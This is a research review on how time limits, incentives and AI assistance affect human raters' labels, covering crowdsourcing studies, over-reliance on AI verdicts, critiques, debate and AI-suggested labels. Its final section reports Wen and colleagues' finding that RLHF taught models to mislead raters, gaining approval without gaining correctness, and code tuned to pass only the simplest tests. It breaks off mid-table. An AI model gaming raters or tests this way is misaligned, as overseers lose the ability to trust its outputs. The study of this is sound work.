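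In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues made workers go so fast that mistakes were inevitable, then corrected the mistakes statistically. Workers watched a stream of images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. Reactions took 378 milliseconds on average in a calibration test, so several more images had gone past by the time workers pressed the key.

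The researchers showed the same images to five people in different random orders to work out which image each person had meant. They treated each keypress as evidence for the images shown roughly 400 milliseconds earlier. Any one keypress could have been a response to several images, but an image that came just before several people's keypresses was probably a dog.

The table compares this method with the usual one, in which three people work at their own pace. Precision is the share of selected items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the category's items that the workers found.

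| What workers looked for | Seconds per item, own pace | Seconds per item, rapid | Precision, own pace / rapid | Recall, own pace / rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.83 |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.74 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
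| Articles on a given topic | 14.3 | 2 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.81 |

Precision hardly changed, but recall fell, especially for scenes that take some interpretation. Adding workers could make up the loss. With ten workers, recall on images rose to 0.96, matching the average for self-paced workers in about a fifth of the time.

However, 72% of the images that the rapid method missed were unusual examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a collection of dog photographs made this way would have many labradors and few otterhounds.

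The method also failed when workers had to press the key for images without a dog. Recall was only 0.31 until the researchers slowed the stream to half a second per image, which raised it to 0.90. People can spot a dog at a glance, but they have to look over the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Judging an AI answer to be correct is more like making sure there is no dog. A rater can reject the answer after finding one wrong date, but has to rule out an error in every sentence to accept it.

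### A time limit that seemed to help

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported "unexpected benefits" from limiting the time raters had to judge whether a document was relevant to a search, even though such judgments take some reading. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full. Crowd workers in the United States and India rated documents on a four-level scale of relevance, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the majority verdicts and experts' ratings.

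The first experiment had no time limit, and the median judgment took 13 seconds. Judgments that took between about 5 and 25 seconds matched the experts best. Slower ones matched less well, perhaps because some of those workers were distracted or doing something else.

The second experiment made each document disappear after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, though workers could answer sooner. American workers' agreement with the experts was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. But everyone judged the 30-second documents first, so the higher agreement at 15 seconds may be due to practice.

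The third experiment removed this problem by keeping each worker's time limit constant. It used the same documents as the first experiment. Agreement averaged 0.50 with a 15-second limit, 0.48 with a 30-second limit, and about 0.49 in the first experiment, which had no limit. The limits saved time without lowering quality, but they barely improved the labels.

The fourth experiment, in which workers had to look at the document for an exact time before they could answer, showed a clearer gain. Maddalena also fixed the total working time at 150 seconds per document, which could be divided among 25 people at 6 seconds each, 3 people at 50 seconds each, or something in between.

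| Viewing time and number of people | Agreement with experts, US workers | Agreement with experts, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds, 25 people | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 25 seconds, 6 people | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 seconds, 5 people | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 seconds, 3 people | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| No limit, 5 people (first experiment) | 0.50 | 0.47 |

A fixed 30-second viewing time sets a minimum as well as a maximum. Without a limit, a quarter of the American workers' judgments took less than 7 seconds. The improvement may therefore come as much from making people look longer as from stopping them from lingering. A test with only a minimum time would have shown which mattered more.

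The best viewing time is also uncertain, because the experiment covered only 40 documents on five topics and the results were erratic. Indian workers' agreement was 0.48 at 13.7 seconds, 0.34 at 16.7 and 0.40 at 21.5. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better, although crowd workers might have struggled with these two topics however long they had.

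### Questions that a time limit makes hard

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to find questions that people cannot answer by skimming. The researchers built a reading test from stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. One group of workers read a question and its four answer options, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and they had 5 seconds to answer. Another group read the whole passage and answered 20 questions with no time limit, which took about 50 to 60 minutes. Both groups earned roughly $16 or $17 an hour, including bonuses for accuracy, so a difference in hourly pay is unlikely to explain the results.

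Judging by their bonuses, the workers with a 45-second limit answered about half of their questions correctly, where guessing would have given a quarter. Pang and colleagues classed 49.9% of the finished test's 6,737 questions as hard because most of the five timed workers got them wrong. When new readers without a limit answered a sample, their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others, so most of the hard questions were answerable with more time.

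The question "What is Russell's greatest fear?" was easy, while "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" was hard. Searching for "Chevrolet" would take a reader to the ad, but working out how Sara feels about it may take more reading. Adding more timed workers would not reliably produce the right answer to the hard question, because most of the first five missed it.

The amount of reading a question requires explains only part of its difficulty. Readers without a time limit thought 26.1% of the hard questions required at least a third of the passage, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. Many hard questions must have depended on a paragraph or two that hurried readers failed to find or understand.

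The question writers earned bonuses for questions that most timed workers got wrong and untimed readers got right, so the 49.9% figure does not estimate how often time limits spoil judgments in general. But a rater who has a minute to judge a model's answer about a long document is in much the same position as the timed group. Raters of AI outputs may get more time, such as the 3 or 10 minutes Wen and colleagues allowed, and how much that helps again depends on the reading the question requires.

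### Five minutes for an expert question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Reviewers with graduate degrees checked the submissions, with instructions that gave an estimate of 3 to 5 minutes per question. They had to consider whether the stated answer made sense, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, though they were free to do so. A reviewer who approved a question therefore judged it clear, difficult and suitable, but did not necessarily judge its answer to be right.

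FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research conflicted with 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. Phan and colleagues then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimate that the disagreement rate for the whole public benchmark is 15.4%.

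Some of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how each team counted errors. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply. If they had flagged every question that even one expert disputed, their figure would have been 25%. Some answers also rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which reviewers often cannot confirm by searching the literature.

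The way the questions were selected would produce many of the errors even if the five-minute rule were changed or dropped. Contributors tried each question on leading AI models, and only questions that the models got wrong went to reviewers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so the question goes to reviewers.

This filter can turn a small error rate into a large one. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them produced questions that went to reviewers. If 4% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these passed the filter, they would account for about 2,800 of the 13,000 questions, or about 22%.

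Reviewers with more time might have caught more of these errors, but there was no such group to compare them with. To measure the effect of the time limit, researchers would have to randomly assign the same questions to reviewers with either five minutes or several hours, then check the answers independently.

### Why time spent is a poor measure of care

A developer who cannot verify labels may lose good ones by discarding those that raters produced fastest, because fast work is not always careless. Han, Maddalena and colleagues found in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* that experienced crowd workers use shortcuts to finish sooner and so earn more per hour. Slow work can also be careless. In the enthymeme study, the labellers consistently reported that the quality of their work fell significantly after two hours.

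In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read and how long they took. They hired 300 people to choose the more helpful of two AI responses, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. They blurred the text, and raters moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time.

In 54% of judgments, raters went back to the prompt or a response after moving on from it. Raters who agreed with each other re-read in this way more often, while those who disagreed switched more between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Re-reading to confirm a choice and switching between responses out of indecision both add time, so total time doesn't distinguish them.

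These are correlations, and a likely explanation is that closely matched responses make people both hesitate and disagree. Agreement between raters also doesn't show that their judgments were accurate. The mouse tracking slowed some people down, so the exact timings may not apply to ordinary reading. The raters received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which rewarded finishing quickly.

Raters who took their time could still miss part of the text. They tended to skip words near the end of a response, especially in the response they rejected. A mistake in the last sentence may therefore not affect the label. Total time would not show that a rater had skipped words, but a record of which words the rater uncovered might.

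### Decision time as a measure of preference

A rater's hesitation may be more useful as a sign of how strongly they prefer one output to another. When a preference is strong, its strength is hard to estimate from choices alone. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, a rater picks the preferred output 98.2% of the time if the gap in value is 2, and 99.8% of the time if it is 3. It would take hundreds of comparisons to tell these rates apart. But between the same two gaps, the average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

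If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the two drift-diffusion formulas combine into a simple one for a = 1:

r = average choice / average decision time

For the gap of 2, the average choice is 0.964 and the average time 0.482, which gives 2 again.

Dividing one average by the other is risky because any error in the estimated time carries over to the estimated value. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit rough models of the values and decision times first, then train the final reward model with a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) in which small mistakes in the rough models largely cancel out. They prove that for linear reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as values get larger, while adding decision times makes it grow much more slowly. Their method also beat training on choices alone in experiments with synthetic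 and partly synthetic data, including an image task.

Strength of preference is harder to infer from response time when the texts are long. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) divides response time into a fixed period for taking in the options and a decision time, and only the decision time depends on the strength of preference. Two chatbot responses may take a minute or more to read, and that time varies with their length and difficulty, so a small difference in decision time is hard to detect.

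Raters also differ in speed. To account for this, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within similar groups, such as judgments by the same rater, and uses only their order from fastest to slowest. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as standard training to reach the same performance. Its test with language models used agreement between raters instead of response times, so that test is not evidence that timing helps with text.

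Tools could make response times misleading. Suppose a rater finds two answers about the Forth Bridge equally convincing, then searches for ten minutes and discovers that one gives the wrong opening year. The rater now has a strong preference, but a method that treats slow choices as weak preferences would record a near tie. To avoid this, the developer would have to time the search separately from the final decision.

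## When raters have an AI assistant

An AI assistant can save raters much of the time they would spend searching, reading and checking. It can also do part of the judging, so that the label reflects the assistant's output more than the rater's opinion. How much raters judge for themselves depends on what the assistant shows them.

Suppose a rater is checking an answer that gives 1887 as the year the Forth Bridge opened. An assistant could list some web pages, quote a sentence that gives the year as 1890, explain why this contradicts the answer, or just display the word "Inaccurate". A rater who sees the quoted sentence still has to compare two dates, while one who sees only "Inaccurate" can either accept the verdict or research the date without help.

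| What the assistant shows | How it can inform the rater | How it can replace the rater's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | They include pages the rater would have missed | The assistant's query decides which pages the rater sees |
| Selected quotes | They point to the sentence that settles the question | They leave out sentences that point the other way |
| Reasoning | It connects the evidence to the claim | The rater follows the argument without checking the evidence |
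| A verdict | It adds a second opinion | The rater copies it |
| A confidence score | It indicates how far to trust the verdict | A high score discourages checking |
| A critique | It draws attention to a flaw | The rater considers only the flaws it lists |
| Two opposed arguments | Each exposes weaknesses in the other | The rater picks the more persuasive one |

Raters over-rely on an assistant if they do worse with it than without it on the cases where it is wrong. This can happen even while the labels improve overall. Suppose an assistant judges 80 of 100 answers correctly, and a rater working alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant is right. If the rater copies every verdict, the developer gets the same labels it could have got from the assistant alone. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the rater is now wrong on all 20 answers that the assistant misjudges, and would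 have got about 14 of them right working alone.

### Ten versions of one task

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the forms in this table. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. All raters could research the sentences on the web, even those without an assistant, so the experiment measured what an assistant adds to ordinary searching.

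The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotes, explain how the quotes related to each claim, and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, and this was a fairly good guide to accuracy.

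Ten groups of about 72 people each then judged the sentences on which confidence was low. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. The main analysis covers 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, on which the assistant's verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

Of the nine kinds of assistance tested, only search results combined with selected quotes raised accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). One caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and the accuracy figures for right and wrong verdicts also imply 67.3%. The gain is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the team compared all nine kinds with the same baseline. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one reaching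 p = 0.023 would be roughly one in five.

The evidence of over-reliance is stronger. Raters who saw the verdict along with the quotes and reasoning did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
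| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Adding a confidence score to this full output did not prevent over-reliance, and raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, lowered accuracy on these cases by less, and the drops were not statistically significant. Search results without selected quotes made no measurable difference in either column.

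Quotes may have avoided the problem because a rater can read an accurate quote and reach the opposite verdict when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If the assistant also explains that conclusion, the rater first has to find the mistake in the explanation.

Warnings and higher pay did little to reduce raters' reliance on the AI. Raters saw repeated notices that its output could be misleading. In a further test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their labels right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong then rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning relied on them just as heavily as before. The bonus rewarded overall accuracy, so raters may have thought that copying a convincing verdict was a good way to earn it.

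Three people from a separate pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but the paper does not report how often the three agreed. The assistant was trained on demonstrations by another trained pool, so it may have picked up professional conventions about what counts as accurate. Part of any improvement could then come from assisted raters adopting those conventions, which would change what their labels measure as well as correct errors.

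### Sending raters only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues focused on low-confidence sentences because they did not need people to judge the rest. Under confidence-based routing, the developer accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to human raters. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of unassisted raters. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

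Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on all the others raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters had search results and quotes. Routing produced more accurate labels than either the raters or the AI alone, but the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

The second step, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may come as much from practice as from the quotes. The unassisted labels came from the first wave of the study. For the assisted labels, the team reopened the task to everyone who had taken part before, many of whom had become better fact-checkers. In a later wave, individual unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing with these practised raters reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotes, so about half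 of the earlier gain appeared without an assistant.

The fullest assistance now made raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences. Practised raters who saw the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence score were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. This may be because experienced raters could already find the useful pages, so the assistant's main effect was to mislead them when it was wrong. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then uses it for a year may end up with worse labels than if the raters had worked alone.

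### Explanations compared with source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a similar pattern with an early version of ChatGPT. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other readers. In each of five groups, 16 people judged 20 claims each. The unassisted group saw only the claim and no evidence, so the experiment compared assistance with a weaker baseline than the web research in Jain and colleagues' study.

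| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 49% | Not compared here |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and the explanations took less than half the time. But when an explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than guessing would have. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and some wrote that an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even where the quotes or the reasoning were faulty. Reading the explanations did not make people more accurate than ChatGPT itself, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time.

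Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce over-reliance. One group read an explanation of why the claim was true beside an explanation of why it was false, and another read ChatGPT's usual explanation together with the passages. Both reduced it, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did.

### When the assistant gives only a probability

An assistant can show a rater how likely a claim is to be true without giving any evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested this kind of assistance in 2024. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The assistant was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.

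In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the probability shown. The researchers used the results to work out which cases people should judge and what to show them, then tested the resulting policies on new participants in a second stage.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
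| The AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

When people judged every statement, seeing the AI's probability helped them, though they still did slightly worse than the AI. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing them the probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was small because the AI put the probability of truth in those remaining cases between about one third and two thirds, which gives a rater very little information. A quote can let a rater settle the question even when the assistant's confidence is low, which may be why Jain and colleagues found a benefit on uncertain cases and Agarwal and colleagues did not.

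The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people trust AI too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that people trusted it too little. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's number would have added only 0.1.

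The results are compatible because the studies used different cases and gave raters different assistance. Jain and colleagues' raters saw persuasive reasoning about sentences on which the AI was often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a number, and they became less accurate on statements the AI usually got right. Telling all raters to be more sceptical of AI might have helped the first group but would have made the second group's labels worse.

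Confident estimates from the AI also led participants to check less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance. This did not make their own findings much worse, except on the rare statements that the AI rated as probably false.

For the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web search. Sol alone matched the gold labels on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still have sent 13.9% of statements to people but raised accuracy only to 86.7%. Showing people Sol's probability and letting them decide every case would have lowered accuracy to 83.0%. The revision used no new human participants, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

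Sol's true accuracy may be even higher than 86.4%. The researchers inspected 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 of them the gold label was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion held for all the disagreements, Sol would be wrong on only about 5% of the statements, less often than the people who made the gold labels, and human raters would have very little to correct.

### Several answers, or part of the task

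Some assistants offer several possible answers so that raters have to choose among them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The questions covered facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception detection. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was lowest, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

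Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the assistant did not clearly help them catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but that term usually means that people do worse when the model is wrong, and here they did not.

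A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found an actual loss. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and possible cases of deception. One assistant, a Claude Sonnet model, offered up to three answers in random order. The other, a Gemini model, split each item into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

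| Majority verdict of three raters | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | Not compared |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | Not compared | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted raters corrected far fewer of the models' errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini. Offering raters alternative answers did not solve the problem, because they seldom chose the right one. In one set of items about deception, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong when another on the list was correct. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the correct one, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

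Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They also sorted the items by what each model answered on its own, which was not always the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models used for sorting could search the web, but the assistants could not. This may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these sets. But on a set of questions about bias and fairness, both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

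Dividing a task into smaller questions can also leave out the most important one. In Xu and colleagues' version of this method, people did better on long reading passages but no better at detecting deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was trying to deceive someone. In Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions on one set of factual items, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

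These losses are not inevitable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. They were checking each case against a list of legal requirements, which may make a wrong recommendation easier to spot than a flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

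### Critiques

A critique describes possible flaws in an output, but the rater still judges it. OpenAI researchers developed this approach before most of these experiments. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the approach to code with a model called CriticGPT. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of that work, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

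An AI critic that reports more problems also tends to report more that don't exist. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug. A rater working alone catches 8 of the bugs and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 good programs, which makes 84 correct labels. With a thorough critic, the same rater catches 15 bugs but wrongly rejects 12 good programs because of false reports. That makes 83 correct labels, one fewer than before, even though the rater catches almost twice as many bugs. Whether this is an improvement depends on which worries the developer more, accepting bad code or rejecting good code.

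Raters who all see the same critique may also converge on the same opinion. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read one AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This example only illustrates the risk, because four people are too few to measure the effect and they were not the original reviewers. One of the four also consulted the research paper and warned that the critique could be biased.

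### When two AIs argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The idea is that a false answer should be harder to defend when an opponent can point out its mistakes.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer it has been assigned, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. The AI's argument is weak evidence, since it would have argued for the opposite answer if assigned it. Debate gives the judge a second argument to compare it with. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the AI is often made to defend a wrong answer, whereas a real assistant usually tries to give the right one.

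Early results on debate depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. Short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. In this setting, debaters can show the judge quotations that software has verified, so the judge knows they are genuine. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that training debaters to be more persuasive helped further.

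Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently improve on judges who answered the question themselves. A later study that Carro and colleagues cite found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense because if neither debater knows where the mistake is, neither can show it to the judge.

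More recent experiments tested people who started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who heard one advocate became more confident whether or not they were right.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The claims were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to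 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

Some of that gain could have occurred without people learning which statement was true. Participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised accuracy by almost 9 of the 16 points. The remaining 7 or so points would require the debate to have pushed people toward the right answer. In a version with several judges, whose votes had different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, well above chance. AI judges did not benefit as consistently, and one became somewhat less accurate.

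Neither experiment compared debate with letting people search the web. Jain and colleagues came close, since all their raters could search. Raters who saw a debate were 64.9% accurate, slightly below unassisted raters, but the difference was not significant. They did not over-rely on the wrong argument, but they did not benefit from the right one either. The researchers point out that their model was not trained to argue both sides, and that the two arguments were twice as long as any other form of assistance, so raters may have ignored them.

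Debate therefore looks most useful when the AI has information that the rater cannot easily look up, and a verified quotation or other evidence can prove at least part of it. Debate also seems to help people reconsider mistaken beliefs. For ordinary factual claims that a rater can check online, there is little evidence that reading a debate is better than reading a good source.

### Suggested labels when no answer is correct

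Many labels have no correct answer to compare them with. If raters are deciding which themes a conversation touches on, an assistant's suggestion might remind them of something they missed or lead them to a reading they would not otherwise have chosen. Either would bring the label closer to the suggestion.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects the labels people choose. They hired 410 people to label excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, choosing any that applied from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a list below the text or already highlighted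 on the form.

Without suggestions, the human majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. People still accepted the suggestions when told that they came from AI. The share of suggested labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so the labels looked more reliable when judged by agreement, the usual test.

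People with suggestions reported more confidence in their work but were no faster. In the main experiment, they spent between 66 and 79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without, partly because the researchers also asked them to rate the suggestions. They failed simple attention checks about as often as people without suggestions, so they had not stopped reading. Most likely, they considered each suggestion, found it defensible and accepted it. With 20 labels to choose from, many more are defensible than a person would think of alone.

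An AI's suggestions can change the conclusions people draw from the data. Without suggestions, the majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the least common of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions as a list, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department reading the second set would think that statistics had persuaded far more people, although the conversations were the same.

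A developer might still prefer the assisted labels if people endorse them after reflection. In an online discussion of the DeepMind work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values, but that time pressure, incentives and the form of the question can make their answers inaccurate. They suggested that an AI might help people notice their biases and think through what their values imply. A commenter objected that people's conclusions also change with what they happen to read and how someone frames an argument, so it is unclear which answer is accurate. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment supports the concern about framing, because raters labeled the same excerpts differently when suggestions were on the screen.

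The effect is easier to judge when developers use the labels to score a model. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 score of 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people made after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. For one label, about trust in community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, against labels people had made with its suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

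Labels made this way could also favour models that resemble the assistant. Llama's answers matched GPT-4's (F1 score of 0.62) more closely than they matched the unassisted human labels (0.44). If a developer used GPT-4 to suggest labels and then tested several models on them, GPT-4 would have an unfair advantage, and models that apply the labels as it does would probably have a smaller one. A model that agreed better with unassisted people could score lower.

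## What models learn from labels made under limits

When raters accept a kind of mistake because they cannot check for it, training on their labels will not remove that mistake and may make it more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies how this happens by distinguishing three rewards, or ways of scoring the same output.

| Reward | What it stands for | Reading questions | Programs |
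|---|---|---|---|
| R* | The correct standard | The answer chosen by three to five readers with no time limit | Passing every test, about 34 per problem |
| R_human | What people approve in practice | Verdicts after up to 3 minutes with the story | Verdicts after up to 10 minutes, with the ability to run the code |
| R_train | The automatic score used in training | A reward model's prediction | Passing the two simplest tests |

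Developers want a high R*, can collect only a limited amount of R_human, and train on R_train. A model can learn to raise R_train without raising R*, but people can sometimes tell. For example, an earlier summarisation model scored well on an automatic measure by writing summaries that anyone could see were barely readable. The danger is greater when R_train has the same weaknesses as the raters, because people may then miss the flaws in outputs that exploit the score.

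### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a test Pang and colleagues built from long stories and articles. Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options and trained a model to pick one and argue for it. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge the model's answer with access to the story and the model's argument. For programming, they hired ten students who knew Python and could write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

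In a pilot, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly with small, simple inputs. Wen and colleagues had too few human labels to train a reward model for code, so they imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

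The reading experiments used two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. In all three experiments, RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct, but people approved its outputs more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
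|---|---|---|---|---|
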